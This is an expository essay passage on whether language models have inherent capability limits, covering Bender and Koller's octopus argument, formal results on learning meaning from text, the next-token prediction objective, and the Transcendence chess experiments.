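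The larger vocabulary helps because a model working through a long chain has to find its place. Kraus and colleagues gave every position its own label, a "signpost", and had the model record each change as an old value and a new one. They trained models with 25 million parameters on inputs of up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60. The new format for the written steps was enough to raise the limit on input length. On the five-object task, signposts alone let the models handle inputs about 1.7 times as long as those in training, and recording the changes as well improved the results further. Signposts in the prompt also generally helped three existing language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

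A change in architecture can also move the limit. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped transformers, which gain extra steps without writing any text by running the same layers several times before producing a token.

These results depend on how many steps a system can take in sequence, not on whether it understands what it is doing. The 2022 theorem would apply even if a mathematician who understood permutations perfectly had set the transformer's parameters by hand. A person who understands the cups completely would also fail if she had one second to follow 1,000 instructions. A short computer program that looks up each step in the table gets every answer right without understanding anything.

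### A looser use of "ceiling"

Three business-school researchers, Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), use the word much more loosely in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*. They cite the phrase "stochastic parrots", describe language models as statistical pattern-matchers, and conclude that the models have an "inherent accuracy ceiling". Most of their evidence is test results and experience with products, which establish weaker claims.

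| Evidence that Hasan and colleagues cite | What it supports |
|---|---|
| At least 62% of the C programs that nine models wrote had security vulnerabilities | Present failure |
| Performance fell by 39% on average when users gave their instructions bit by bit over a conversation | Unreliability |
| In a test with over 25,000 people, leading models were only slightly more persuasive than models about a tenth of their size | Slowing progress |
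| Text from a leading model cost roughly 20 to 40 times as much as text from a mid-range one | High cost |
| Models lack "semantic understanding and explanatory depth" | Lack of understanding |

They also cite puzzle experiments by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, in which models' accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain difficulty. A sudden collapse looks more like a limit than a gradual decline does, but the result is only about the models tested.

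Some of the paper's other evidence points the other way. Hasan and colleagues describe BloombergGPT, a model trained mainly for finance, which was more accurate than GPT-3 on financial tasks but worse at other things. They present this as a trade-off between accuracy and generality. GPT-4 then beat BloombergGPT on financial tasks and was also more general. In their diagram, each level of hidden complexity has its own trade-off curve, and more complex systems are on higher curves. The diagram therefore shows a limit for a given amount of engineering, which more engineering can raise. They also report that the cost of GPT-4-level performance on difficult science questions had been falling about 40-fold a year.

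Hasan and colleagues partly concede the point. They call the ceiling a "practical boundary" and say that its strategic importance is "not absolute", because it depends on how well people do the same job. A practical boundary may be all that matters to a manager deciding what to delegate this year, but it doesn't justify calling the ceiling "inherent".

To show that being a pattern-matcher limits what a system can do, an argument must give a reason why some task requires a property that pattern-matchers lack. Merrill and Sabharwal give such a reason for one-pass transformers, because some tasks probably need more sequential steps than a fixed number of layers can supply. Hasan and colleagues don't name any task that pattern-matching rules out in this way.

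## From lack of meaning to lack of ability

In 2020, Bender and Koller gave a reason why language models might be unable to do some tasks. They argued that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, and that a system that hasn't learned it would fail certain tests. The first claim could be true even if the second were false, so each needs its own support.

### The argument about meaning

Bender and Koller start from what people do with language. A speaker has a communicative intent, such as passing on information or asking for something, and chooses words to convey it. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, meaning is a relation

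M ⊆ E × I

which contains every pair (*e*, *i*) where people can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. One such pair might consist of "Open the window!" and a speaker's wish that her guest open the window behind him. To understand an expression is to find the right *i* for a given *e*. An intent is always about something outside language, but that something needn't be physical. Bank accounts, file systems and imaginary worlds all qualify.

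Linguists call the part of an expression's meaning that stays the same in every conversation its conventional or standing meaning. Bender and Koller describe it with a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs expressions with their standing meanings. A listener works out the standing meaning first, then uses what she knows about the situation and the speaker to guess the intent. If a photographer asks her to "do a Napoleon", for example, she has to work out that he wants a pose with one hand inside the coat.

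The argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning connects expressions to something outside language.
2. A language model, in Bender and Koller's strict sense, learns only by predicting strings. Its training data therefore contains expressions but no intents or standing meanings.
3. Expressions alone don't carry enough information to work out which intents or standing meanings go with them.
4. A language model therefore can't learn M or C.

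Most of the dispute is about step 3, which is certainly true of some words. In a mirror image of our world, with left and right swapped, people would write exactly the same texts as us, but their word "left" would refer to the side we call right. A system that has only read the texts can't tell which world they come from. Yet it could answer every written question about left and right correctly, because the correct answers are the same in both worlds.

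It is hard to infer a limit on what a system can do in written tasks from its lack of meaning. If some part of meaning makes no difference to what people write, a system can write as they do without it. If it does make a difference, the text contains evidence about it, and the system's ability depends on whether it can get enough of that evidence to handle new cases.

### The octopus, the catapult and the bear

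Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded alone on separate desert islands and type messages to each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, who can't visit or see the islands, taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns. In time he learns to predict how B will reply to A, and he notices which words turn up in similar contexts. He has never seen any of the things they write about, so he couldn't pick a coconut out of a row of objects.

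One day the octopus feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. He may well fool A as long as they only exchange trivial news about their day, because such messages are mostly social and only have to be coherent.

Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed instructions for building it and asks how it went and what he would improve. The octopus can't build one because he doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But he has noticed that these words occur in similar contexts to "nails" and "mango", and that B used to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that reply. A may accept it as meaningful, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.

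Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller say that the octopus has no idea what she means, and that A would now discover his deception if the bear didn't eat her first.

The octopus story resembles the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. But Searle assumed that the answers were flawless and denied that any understanding lay behind them. His argument, even if right, doesn't limit what machines can do. Bender and Koller expect the octopus's answers to go wrong, so their argument can be tested in a way that Searle's can't.

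### The linking premise

Step 4 concerns what a system has learned. To derive a limit on what the system can do, a critic has to add a linking premise that no system without M can do a particular task. Bender and Koller offer several candidates for this premise.

| Task | What the answer consists of | What they say is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out a coconut | A choice between physical objects | Any experience of the objects |
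| Build the catapult | A physical device | Knowledge of what "rope" and "coconut" refer to |
| Suggest improvements to the catapult | Text | The same |
| Design a weapon against the bear | Text | An accurate mapping between words and things, along with reasoning and creative thinking |
| Complete "Three plus five equals" | Text | A link between the words and the world of arithmetic |
| State the output of a Java program | Text | Examples of programs' inputs and outputs |
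| Count the jumping dogs in a photo | A number | Any connection between the text and the photos in training |

A text-only model has no camera or hands, so it can't pick out a coconut or build a catapult, whatever it has learned. Nobody disputes this, so the interesting cases are tasks where both the question and the answer are text.

Bender and Koller argue that people constantly form new intentions about a changing world, so to keep up without learning meaning, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. They leave out a third possibility, that he could learn rules that cover new cases. There are 810,000 ways to add one three-digit number to another, but the school method needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. A pocket calculator uses rules of this kind without any communicative intent. Finding out whether language models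 learn such rules requires examining the models.

Bender and Koller discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. If these became as accurate as systems trained on translated examples, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion about meaning. But they also mention another interpretation, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who accepts this interpretation can keep the conclusion about meaning, but gives up the premise that a system without understanding can't translate accurately. The same response is available for every task that a model turns out to be able to do, and each time the supposed limit applies to fewer tasks.

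### What the models did with the bear and the sum

Bender and Koller tried two of their tasks on GPT-2. In one, someone with only sticks asks for help against a bear, and GPT-2 generated "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a more elaborate prompt, in which a man called Robinson asks a survivalist for help, and took the first five continuations. In one, the survivalist advises Robinson to punch the bear and run to the store, and in another, to hold the sticks over his head until his heart stops and he feels no fear. A third was only the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt". The model had evidently learned which words go with bears and sticks, but none of the advice would have helped.

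When prompted with "Three plus five equals", GPT-2 answered seven, six, ten and five, and once continued with a conversation instead of a number. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". They were claiming a strict limit on ability, so a single system trained only to predict strings would refute them by reliably getting the sum right.

Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried the prompts on GPT-3. The model got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. GPT-3 had only gone through pre-training at that point, so it fell under the claim that no pure language model could do the task. It may have remembered the sum from its training text, which would make its answer weak evidence of understanding, but a remembered answer would still count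 against the claim.

The bear example is harder to judge. Michael points out that Branwen had to engineer his prompt carefully, and that the answer probably drew on published advice about wildlife. Bender and Koller had chosen the bear to illustrate how B copes with something new, anticipates what A needs and invents a solution. Recalling published advice shows little of this, but a person in A's position would still welcome the advice.

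Michael also argues that GPT-2's failures are weaker evidence than they look. The octopus trains on the same task he later has to do, replying as B would. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a web page that begins with a bear chase may well turn into a joke. People also write about unusual things more than obvious ones, so "pigs fly" may be a more likely phrase than "pigs walk". A model can predict such text well and still contain the information needed for a true answer, which the prompt has failed to draw out. This would fit GPT-3's results, which depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

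In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, Gyges cites a test of a later model from Bubeck's 2023 "Sparks" paper. An early version of GPT-4, supposedly trained on text alone, had to find a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested arranging the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book and laying the laptop on top, so that the bottle and the nail had a flat surface to stand on. Gyges adds that text-only models can also explain how to build a catapult. The stacking answer is one selected example, so it doesn't show how often the model would get such problems right. But it counts against the idea that a system needs to have handled eggs and bottles before it can write anything sensible about them.

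Michael thinks that all such trials miss the point of the octopus, which was meant as an illustration, not a diagnostic test. Bender wrote in an online discussion of the paper that it didn't really matter whether the octopus could fool A, and that the story was supposed to show what is missing from the octopus's input. Koller went further. He agreed with the summary that some test will always distinguish a form-only system from one that grasps meaning, and added that unrestricted communication would eventually expose the form-only system.

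Koller's version is a claim about ability, but it doesn't specify which test a model would fail. However many tests a model passes, there could always be another that it would fail, so the claim can't be refuted. For the same reason, nobody can use it to decide which jobs to give a model. The arithmetic claim could be refuted because it was about a specific task.

### Is the conclusion already in the definition?

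Gyges objects that the argument about meaning is circular. If meaning by definition involves something outside language, and the training data consists of language, it follows trivially that the data doesn't contain meaning, and no observation could show otherwise.

Bender and Koller anticipated a complaint about their definition. They replied that they had made it as general as they could, and that a definition that didn't link language to something else would ignore a core function of language, which is to convey what people intend. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't support step 3, which Gyges also overlooks. A learner might be able to infer intents even if they are missing from the data, just as scientists often learn about things they can't observe from the traces those things leave.

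Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, and Hill, a researcher at DeepMind, argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that text contains clues to human concepts because people used those concepts to write it. Similarly, one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced that movement. Piantadosi and Hill also mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Although it was never given a zinc ion in training, it often arranges the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

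Inference of this kind can usually recover a structure without determining what its parts correspond to in the world. Suppose an unseen state, rain or sunshine, determines whether people carry umbrellas, and a learner sees only a list of days with and without umbrellas. If it assumes that there are two hidden states, it can estimate how long each lasts and how often people carry umbrellas in it, but it can't tell which state is rain. One yes-or-no answer would settle that. With ten hidden states there are 3,628,800 ways to assign the names, and about 22 such answers are enough to pick the right one. Michael suggests measuring what a system has learned in roughly this way, by comparing the information in the structure it has worked out with the information still needed to connect that structure to the world.

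In Michael's own example, the octopus has learned from the cable where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but he doesn't know what any of these words refers to. When he comes ashore, A shows him something light, something dark and so on. He can then pick out lavender, although nobody has ever shown him anything lavender. Michael says the octopus learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender accepted in the same discussion that a learner could in principle learn a lot from a small initial link between words and the world, combined with the structure of language.

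In favourable cases, the octopus might get the toehold without a teacher. Suppose he had a camera. Some of the colours it records are also more alike than others, and if these similarities are irregular enough, there may be only one good way to match them with the relations between colour words. This works only where the pattern is asymmetrical. The words "left" and "right" in the mirror world form a perfectly symmetrical pattern, so matching can't separate them.

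Someone who accepts the toehold can still say that a system can't learn M from text alone, because text never supplies the final connection. But this version of the thesis allows a system to learn nearly all the structure from text, and that structure is what it needs to answer a written question about lavender.

### Other accounts of meaning

Piantadosi and Hill go further and reject the idea that meaning depends on reference, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such thing can exist. They know what a postage stamp is, and would still recognise one if a country made its stamps out of glass or sold them only online. On this account, something is a stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone delivers the letter. The word gets its meaning from its relations to "payment", "letter" and "delivery",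 which philosophers call its conceptual role. A system trained on text can learn much of that role.

Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that models have learned human meaning in full. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role, and accept that models trained on pictures as well as text match human judgements better than models trained on text alone. They compare the octopus to someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O. That person lacks part of the concept and couldn't identify water by its chemistry, but can still talk sensibly about drinking and swimming. On this view, a gap in meaning causes failures only on tasks that depend on the missing part.

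They also argue that you can't determine a system's meanings from its architecture or training data, because conceptual roles depend on how its internal states relate to each other. If that is correct, knowing that a model learned by predicting text isn't enough to establish a limit on what it can do. Someone would have to examine the model's internal states or test it.

Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, takes a more radical position, based on the linguist Witold Mańczak's definition of language as everything that people say and write. To use the word "justice" correctly, a model has to master its relations to "law", "fairness", "crime" and thousands of other words. Borchmann considers it irrelevant whether this amounts to human-like understanding, just as nobody refuses to use a calculator because it doesn't know what 1 + 2 means. He thinks a model should be judged by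 whether it has mastered the internal logic of the text it was given.

Borchmann's definition makes text sufficient, much as Bender and Koller's makes it insufficient. Mańczak was more cautious. He thought people can define most words through other words but must take the meaning of a few as self-evident, and he called describing language without any outside reference a descent into "nebulous darkness". Borchmann's test also leaves out errors that users care about. Even if a model has learned the logic of its training text perfectly, it could still output that a bridge is open when it closed that morning.

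Several other positions lie between these. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) holds that even if meaning comes from a word's role in inference, some of those roles involve perception and action, so some grounding is still necessary. On this view, knowing the word "cat" includes being able to say that there is a cat when you see one. Other philosophers think that what a word refers to depends on the community of speakers. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it because others have used the name before them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that language models' words may refer to things in the same way. It also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

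*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects Bender and Koller's argument with a traditional distinction between what an expression means and what a speaker means by it. This matters for ability because tasks differ in which of the two they require. Checking whether a contract allows subletting mostly requires the meaning of the words, while telling whether "It's cold in here" is a request to close the window requires guessing what the speaker intends. Lacking communicative intent doesn't obviously prevent a system from doing either, since it can predict what a speaker wants without wanting to communicate anything itself.

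None of these theories changes what a model writes. The advice about the catapult is equally good or bad under Bender and Koller's definition and under a theory of conceptual role. In a 2021 chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues concluded that it was by no means obvious that foundation models could achieve understanding, but they knew of no definitive reason to think it impossible. Which theory we choose can determine whether we call an ability "understanding", but ruling out the ability also requires a premise that links meaning to ability.

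### Two theorems about learning from text

Mathematical work has made step 3 more precise. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) builds on Bender and Koller's example of a system that learns Java only from code. Programmers often write assertions, which state that two expressions have the same value. These give a learner indirect evidence about what the code does.

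Merrill and colleagues imagine a learner that can check whether any two expressions are equal in any context, and always gets the right answer. Real text offers far less information than this. After a finite number of checks, the learner has to produce a representation of each expression. A second program, given two of these representations and a context, must always decide correctly whether the expressions are equal in that context, without any further checks.

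The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as in a language of simple sums. To represent "2+2", it goes through the possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first one with the same value, which is "4", and stores that string's position. It stores the same position for "1+3", so the second program only has to compare two numbers.

The learner can fail if values change with the context. Suppose a language contains a secret number *k*, which could be any whole number or infinity, and its programs check whether some number *n* is smaller than *k*. The learner has asked about every *n* up to 1,000, and each time the answer was yes. These answers fit both an infinite *k*, for which the answer is always yes, and *k* = 1,001, for which the answer changes to no at *n* = 1,001. If the learner asks about larger numbers and the answer is still yes,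 a larger finite *k* would also fit, so no finite number of questions is enough.

Unlike the octopus story, this theorem proves that a specified kind of learner must fail at a specified task. Its assumptions are demanding, though, because there must be infinitely many candidates for *k* and the learner must be right in every context. Merrill and colleagues note that if *n* has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million. They say they haven't proved anything about natural languages, but they expect a similar result there because pronouns also change reference with context and much of what people say depends on the state of the world.

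The obstacle is probably not a lack of grounding in the everyday sense, either. Someone who had run the programs for every *n* up to 1,000 would be no closer to knowing *k* and would have to look it up or ask somebody who knows.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved a positive result for a different part of meaning, entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat", but not the other way round. They showed that entailment relations can be extracted from the probabilities of texts if the people who write the texts follow certain rules.

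In the simplest version, speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose half of them believe that John has exactly one cat and half that he has exactly two. Each speaker says two sentences, each of which must be either "John has at least one cat" or "John has at least two cats". Those who believe he has one cat always say the first sentence twice. Those who believe he has two produce each of the four possible ordered pairs a quarter of the time.

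| Text | Share of all texts |
|---|---|
| "At least two", then "at least two" | 12.5% |
| "At least two", then "at least one" | 12.5% |
| "At least one", then "at least one" | 62.5% |
| "At least one", then "at least two" | 12.5% |

By the theorem, *x* entails *y* exactly when "*x*, then *y*" is as probable as "*x*, then *x*". "At least one" and "at least two" are equally common after "at least two", so "at least two" entails "at least one". They are not equally common after "at least one", so "at least one" does not entail "at least two". A learner could work this out from the percentages without knowing what a cat is.

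Real people don't talk like this, since they avoid stating the obvious. The main theorem therefore assumes speakers who weigh the information they give against the effort of giving it, and listeners who take in everything they hear. For such speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when

p(*x*, *y*) / p(*x*, end) = p(*y*, *y*) / p(*y*, end)

where "end" means that the text stops. Each side compares how often *y* comes next with how often the speaker stops instead. Repeating *y* tells the listener nothing new. If *x* entails *y*, saying *y* after *x* tells her nothing new either, so it should be just as rare.

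The theorem also assumes a model that has learned the probabilities perfectly, which no real model has. Merrill and colleagues estimated that approximating the test by counting sentences would take about 10 billion sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the amount of text GPT-3 learned from. For ten-word sentences, it would take about ten million times as much. A language model might need less text if it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that the neural models of 2022 did this well enough for rare sentences.

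Entailment relates sentences to one another, not to the world, so the result has no bearing on M itself. But it does matter for ability, because a system that checks whether a contract permits something, or whether a summary follows from a report, needs to recognise entailment much more than it needs to recognise a cat. For such tasks, a critic can't assume that text lacks the necessary information.

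### Pictures and tested code

Bender and Koller's argument does not cover every system that contains a language model. They write that a system trained on text plus grounding data, such as photographs or records of successful interaction, can conceivably learn meaning "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data". They also exempt models later trained on reading comprehension tests, because the answer keys specify how pieces of text relate in meaning.

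Java was a more awkward case for Bender and Koller, because public Java code contains unit tests, which are short checks that a program gives the right output for a certain input. They concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests. But they say the learner's developer would have to equip it to identify and interpret the tests, and that the learner would then have partial grounding.

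Michael doubts that the learner needs special equipment. If a line of code asserts that the median of 3, 1 and 2 is 2, a model has to work out the median to predict the final number well. Predicting the next token therefore already includes working out the results of small programs without executing them. Ordinary web pages provide similar evidence through worked sums, recipes with results, and questions with answers. If all of this counts as partial grounding, hardly any large collection of text is form alone, and the argument applies to very few existing models.

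Michael also sees a limit to such evidence. Programmers choose what to test, and if they choose systematically, a learner may not be able to tell their habits from the rules of the language. If they tested a function only on short lists, the learner couldn't tell from the tests what it does with long ones. Someone who can run the function can find out by trying a long list, but a learner can't do that by only reading text or looking at a fixed collection of photographs. This limit gives a critic a better basis for a linking premise than the definition of meaning does, because the premise would concern tasks that require a learner to try things out.

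Leading models now learn from pictures, tested code and human ratings as well as text. Gyges concludes that these models have access to meaning by Bender and Koller's own criterion. He adds that applying their argument to these models goes beyond its premises.

He is right about the premises, but his conclusion is too sweeping, because Bender and Koller hold that a model can learn meaning only to the extent that its data represents it, and that extent depends on the kind of data.

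Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose a model in training writes a median function that returns the middle item of a list without sorting it first. For the list 3, 1, 2, it returns 1 instead of 2, so the test fails and training makes that code less likely. The failed test provides evidence about the relation between inputs and outputs, which Bender and Koller said was missing. A lack of access to the meaning of programs therefore can't be used to argue for a limit on what models trained this way can do. A test may still fail to capture what a customer wanted the program for.

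Captioned pictures connect "coconut" and "rope" with how those things look, though they show much less about what "tomorrow" or "promise" means. They also supply the connection between text and photos that was missing from Bender and Koller's question about jumping dogs, so Bender and Koller's argument gives no reason to think a model trained on such pairs couldn't count the dogs.

Bender and Koller's evidence on children suggests that pictures may still not be enough for learning a language. Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German from it, and in an experiment by Patricia Kuhl, infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart from a live speaker but not from television or radio. Bender and Koller conclude that children need joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. But these findings are about young children learning from modest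 amounts of speech, and they don't show that a machine with vastly more data has to learn in the same way.

Human ratings come closest to communicative intent, because a rater who prefers one answer to another reveals something about what she wanted. The information is sparse and comes from people other than the eventual user. A critic can reasonably call any understanding built on captions, tests and ratings thin, but a model with thin understanding can still do a task well. To show a limit on ability, the critic would have to name a task that needs the part of M these sources leave out. A plausible candidate is any task that depends on what a particular person wants on one occasion but hasn't said. A human assistant who got the same message would have to ask what the person wanted, and a chatbot can ask too.

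## From predicting text to being no better than the text

Some people expect language models to be limited by their training objective, regardless of any question about meaning. The objective is the number that training is meant to lower or raise, and in pre-training it measures how well the model predicts text that people wrote. A model that predicted such text perfectly would write exactly as people do, repeating their mistakes along with their knowledge. It seems to follow that a language model can at best match the people who wrote its training text. The blog post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* calls it a common argument that the smartest of those people will tend to be a ceiling for the model.

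Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) give a recent version of the picture behind this argument in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing*. They describe a model's output as the statistically most likely continuation given its training data. In their view, a model produces explanations without checking them against reality, so any checking has to come from another system. They add that a model trained only on astrology would produce answers that are plausible by the standards of astrology. If the training text sets the standard, it is hard to see how a model could do better than the text.

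### What a perfect predictor would output

Averaged over a text of *T* tokens, the −log penalty that pre-training lowers is called the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/*T*) Σ log *q*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *q* is the probability the model assigned to the token *x*ₜ given the tokens before it. If the same opening occurs many times, and the next token is *y* in a share *p*(*y*) of cases, the average penalty at that point is −Σ *p*(*y*) log *q*(*y*). This is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so a perfect predictor outputs the true shares.

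Suppose that 70% of the texts that name Australia's capital say Canberra and 30% say Sydney. A model that gives the two cities probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 would name the right capital more often, but its average penalty is higher, at 0.76. To get the lowest average penalty, a model has to repeat the mistake exactly as often as people make it.

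*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves the argument about matching the writers for a model that predicts perfectly and draws its answers at random from its predictions. The proof assumes that several experts are equally likely to have written the answer to any given question. The model's probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

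The argument depends heavily on the assumption that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Suppose a doctor gets 90% of medical questions and 50% of legal ones right, and a lawyer does the reverse. On an exam with equal numbers of both, each scores 70%. If doctors wrote nearly all the medical text and lawyers nearly all the legal text, a perfect predictor would write like a doctor about medicine and like a lawyer about law, and would score about 90%. It would score higher on the whole exam than any of its sources, though no higher than the doctors on medicine or the lawyers on law.

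### Predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a different objection to the argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He points out that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it.

One of his examples is a web page that lists numbers with their prime factors. To write a line of it, someone can pick the primes 89 and 97, multiply them and write "8633 = 89 × 97". A language model reads from left to right, so it sees 8633 first and has to predict the 89. To do that it has to factor 8633, and the simplest method is to try dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on up to 89, the 24th prime. The writer only had to multiply once. With primes of 300 digits each, a computer can still do the multiplication in an instant, but nobody knows how an ordinary computer could recover the factors in a practical amount of time.

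A model that can't factor might spread its probability evenly over the 24 primes that could be the smaller factor, which gives a penalty of about 3.2. A model that can factor has a penalty close to zero. So the loss keeps falling as the model gets better at factoring, even once it is far better at it than the person who wrote the page.

Much ordinary text has the same feature. Scientists write up results after running the experiment, and reporters describe events that have already happened, but a model predicting their text has to work out the results or events in advance. An author may spend hours revising a paragraph, but the model has to predict each word as it comes. Predicting people's mistakes can also take more ability than making them, because it requires knowing which mistake a particular person will make. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who can play an error-prone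 character without being as error-prone herself.

The objective therefore keeps favouring improvement after a model reaches human level. In the Canberra example, a perfect predictor would still write "Sydney" 30% of the time when it continues ordinary text, but to predict that well, it may need information about who tends to get the capital wrong. A model's default output can be worse than what it could write with a different prompt or after later training.

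None of this shows that training will produce such abilities. Yudkowsky himself says that a GPT model obviously won't succeed at factoring large numbers. The lowest conceivable loss is a poor guide to the loss that a model with a fixed number of layers and parameters will reach, and a model that answers in one pass also faces the limits on sequential steps described earlier.

Training also puts little pressure on a model to develop a rare skill. If one token in ten million is a prime factor on such a list, learning to factor perfectly would lower the average loss by 3.2 divided by ten million, or 0.00000032. Lowering the penalty on a word that makes up 5% of all text by 0.001 would lower the average loss by 0.00005, about 150 times as much. A model with limited capacity will learn how the common word is used long before it learns to factor.

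Yudkowsky goes further and calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Some commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected to this comparison. One replied that the task of being a human doesn't stop at human intelligence either, since more intelligent people do better at it. Another defended Yudkowsky's sentence but added that the same is true of practically every task, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. A third read the post as claiming only that the objective keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. That claim is enough to answer the argument about a ceiling.

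People also often confuse the training objective with the system that training produces. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes this point by comparing models with brains. The neuroscience theory of predictive coding holds that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. If that theory is right, people learned algebra with brains shaped by prediction, but it doesn't follow that a mathematician can only predict sensations.

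### When the most common answer beats every expert

The proof by Zhang and colleagues covers models that draw their answers at random from the predicted probabilities. The software that runs a model usually has a temperature setting, τ, that can make likely tokens even more likely. The standard method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales them so they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while near 0 the model almost always picks the most probable token.

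A model can outperform all of its sources by always choosing the most probable output. Suppose experts find the right move in a certain chess position 60% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among eight wrong moves, at 5% each. A model that has learned these probabilities exactly will also play the right move 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, but it will be right every time if it always plays the most probable move.

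In another position, 55% of the experts fall for the same trap, 35% find the right move, and 5% choose each of two other moves. The lower temperature makes the model worse here.

| Temperature | Right move chosen when errors are scattered | Right move chosen when most experts share an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 28% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Picking the most probable move works like a vote among the experts. It helps only where the right move gets the most votes, and experts who are right 60% of the time on average may still be wrong most of the time in the hardest positions.

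Zhang and colleagues tested this by training transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from lichess.org, a free chess site whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models learned to predict the text of game records character by character, without being given the rules, the players' ratings or a view of the board. To rate the models, the researchers had each play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

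At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score roughly 95% against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither model beat the players it was trained on, as the proof predicts.

The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature of the 1000 model from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits how weak players lose. They play reasonably for much of the game and then blunder at a key moment, and different players make different blunders.

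The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't play better than those players at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who also makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't fully explain the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. They found that players' choices in common positions varied less in the 1500 data than in the other two sets, as this explanation would require. They could only measure this for positions that occurred often, which excludes most of the middle of the game.

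The experiment refutes the claim that a model trained only on prediction can never do better than the people it learned from. It doesn't show that such a model can surpass the best humans. Zhang and colleagues say that their method removes errors and that they have no evidence of it producing solutions a human expert couldn't devise. If nearly all players overlook a move, choosing the most common move won't find it.

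### The mark that prediction leaves

Even if the objective sets no ceiling, it could affect which tasks are hard for a model. The best evidence comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it). They reasoned that a system trained to produce probable text should do worse when the correct answer is improbable text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant.

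One such task is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". You can decode any rot-13 message by moving each letter back 13 places.

McCoy and colleagues prepared three sets of sentences. The probable sentences came from a news site. To make a less probable set, they had another model replace some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length. They shuffled the words of these less probable sentences to make a third set that was barely language, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, with the temperature at zero. A separate test showed that both models could spell over 99% of common words, so an inability to identify the letters in words doesn't explain their failures.

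| What GPT-4 had to do | Accuracy in the more probable case | Accuracy in the less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13, with a probable or an improbable answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words, with a probable or an improbable answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, using a common or a rare version of its rules | 42% | 23% |
| Encode a probable or an improbable sentence in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

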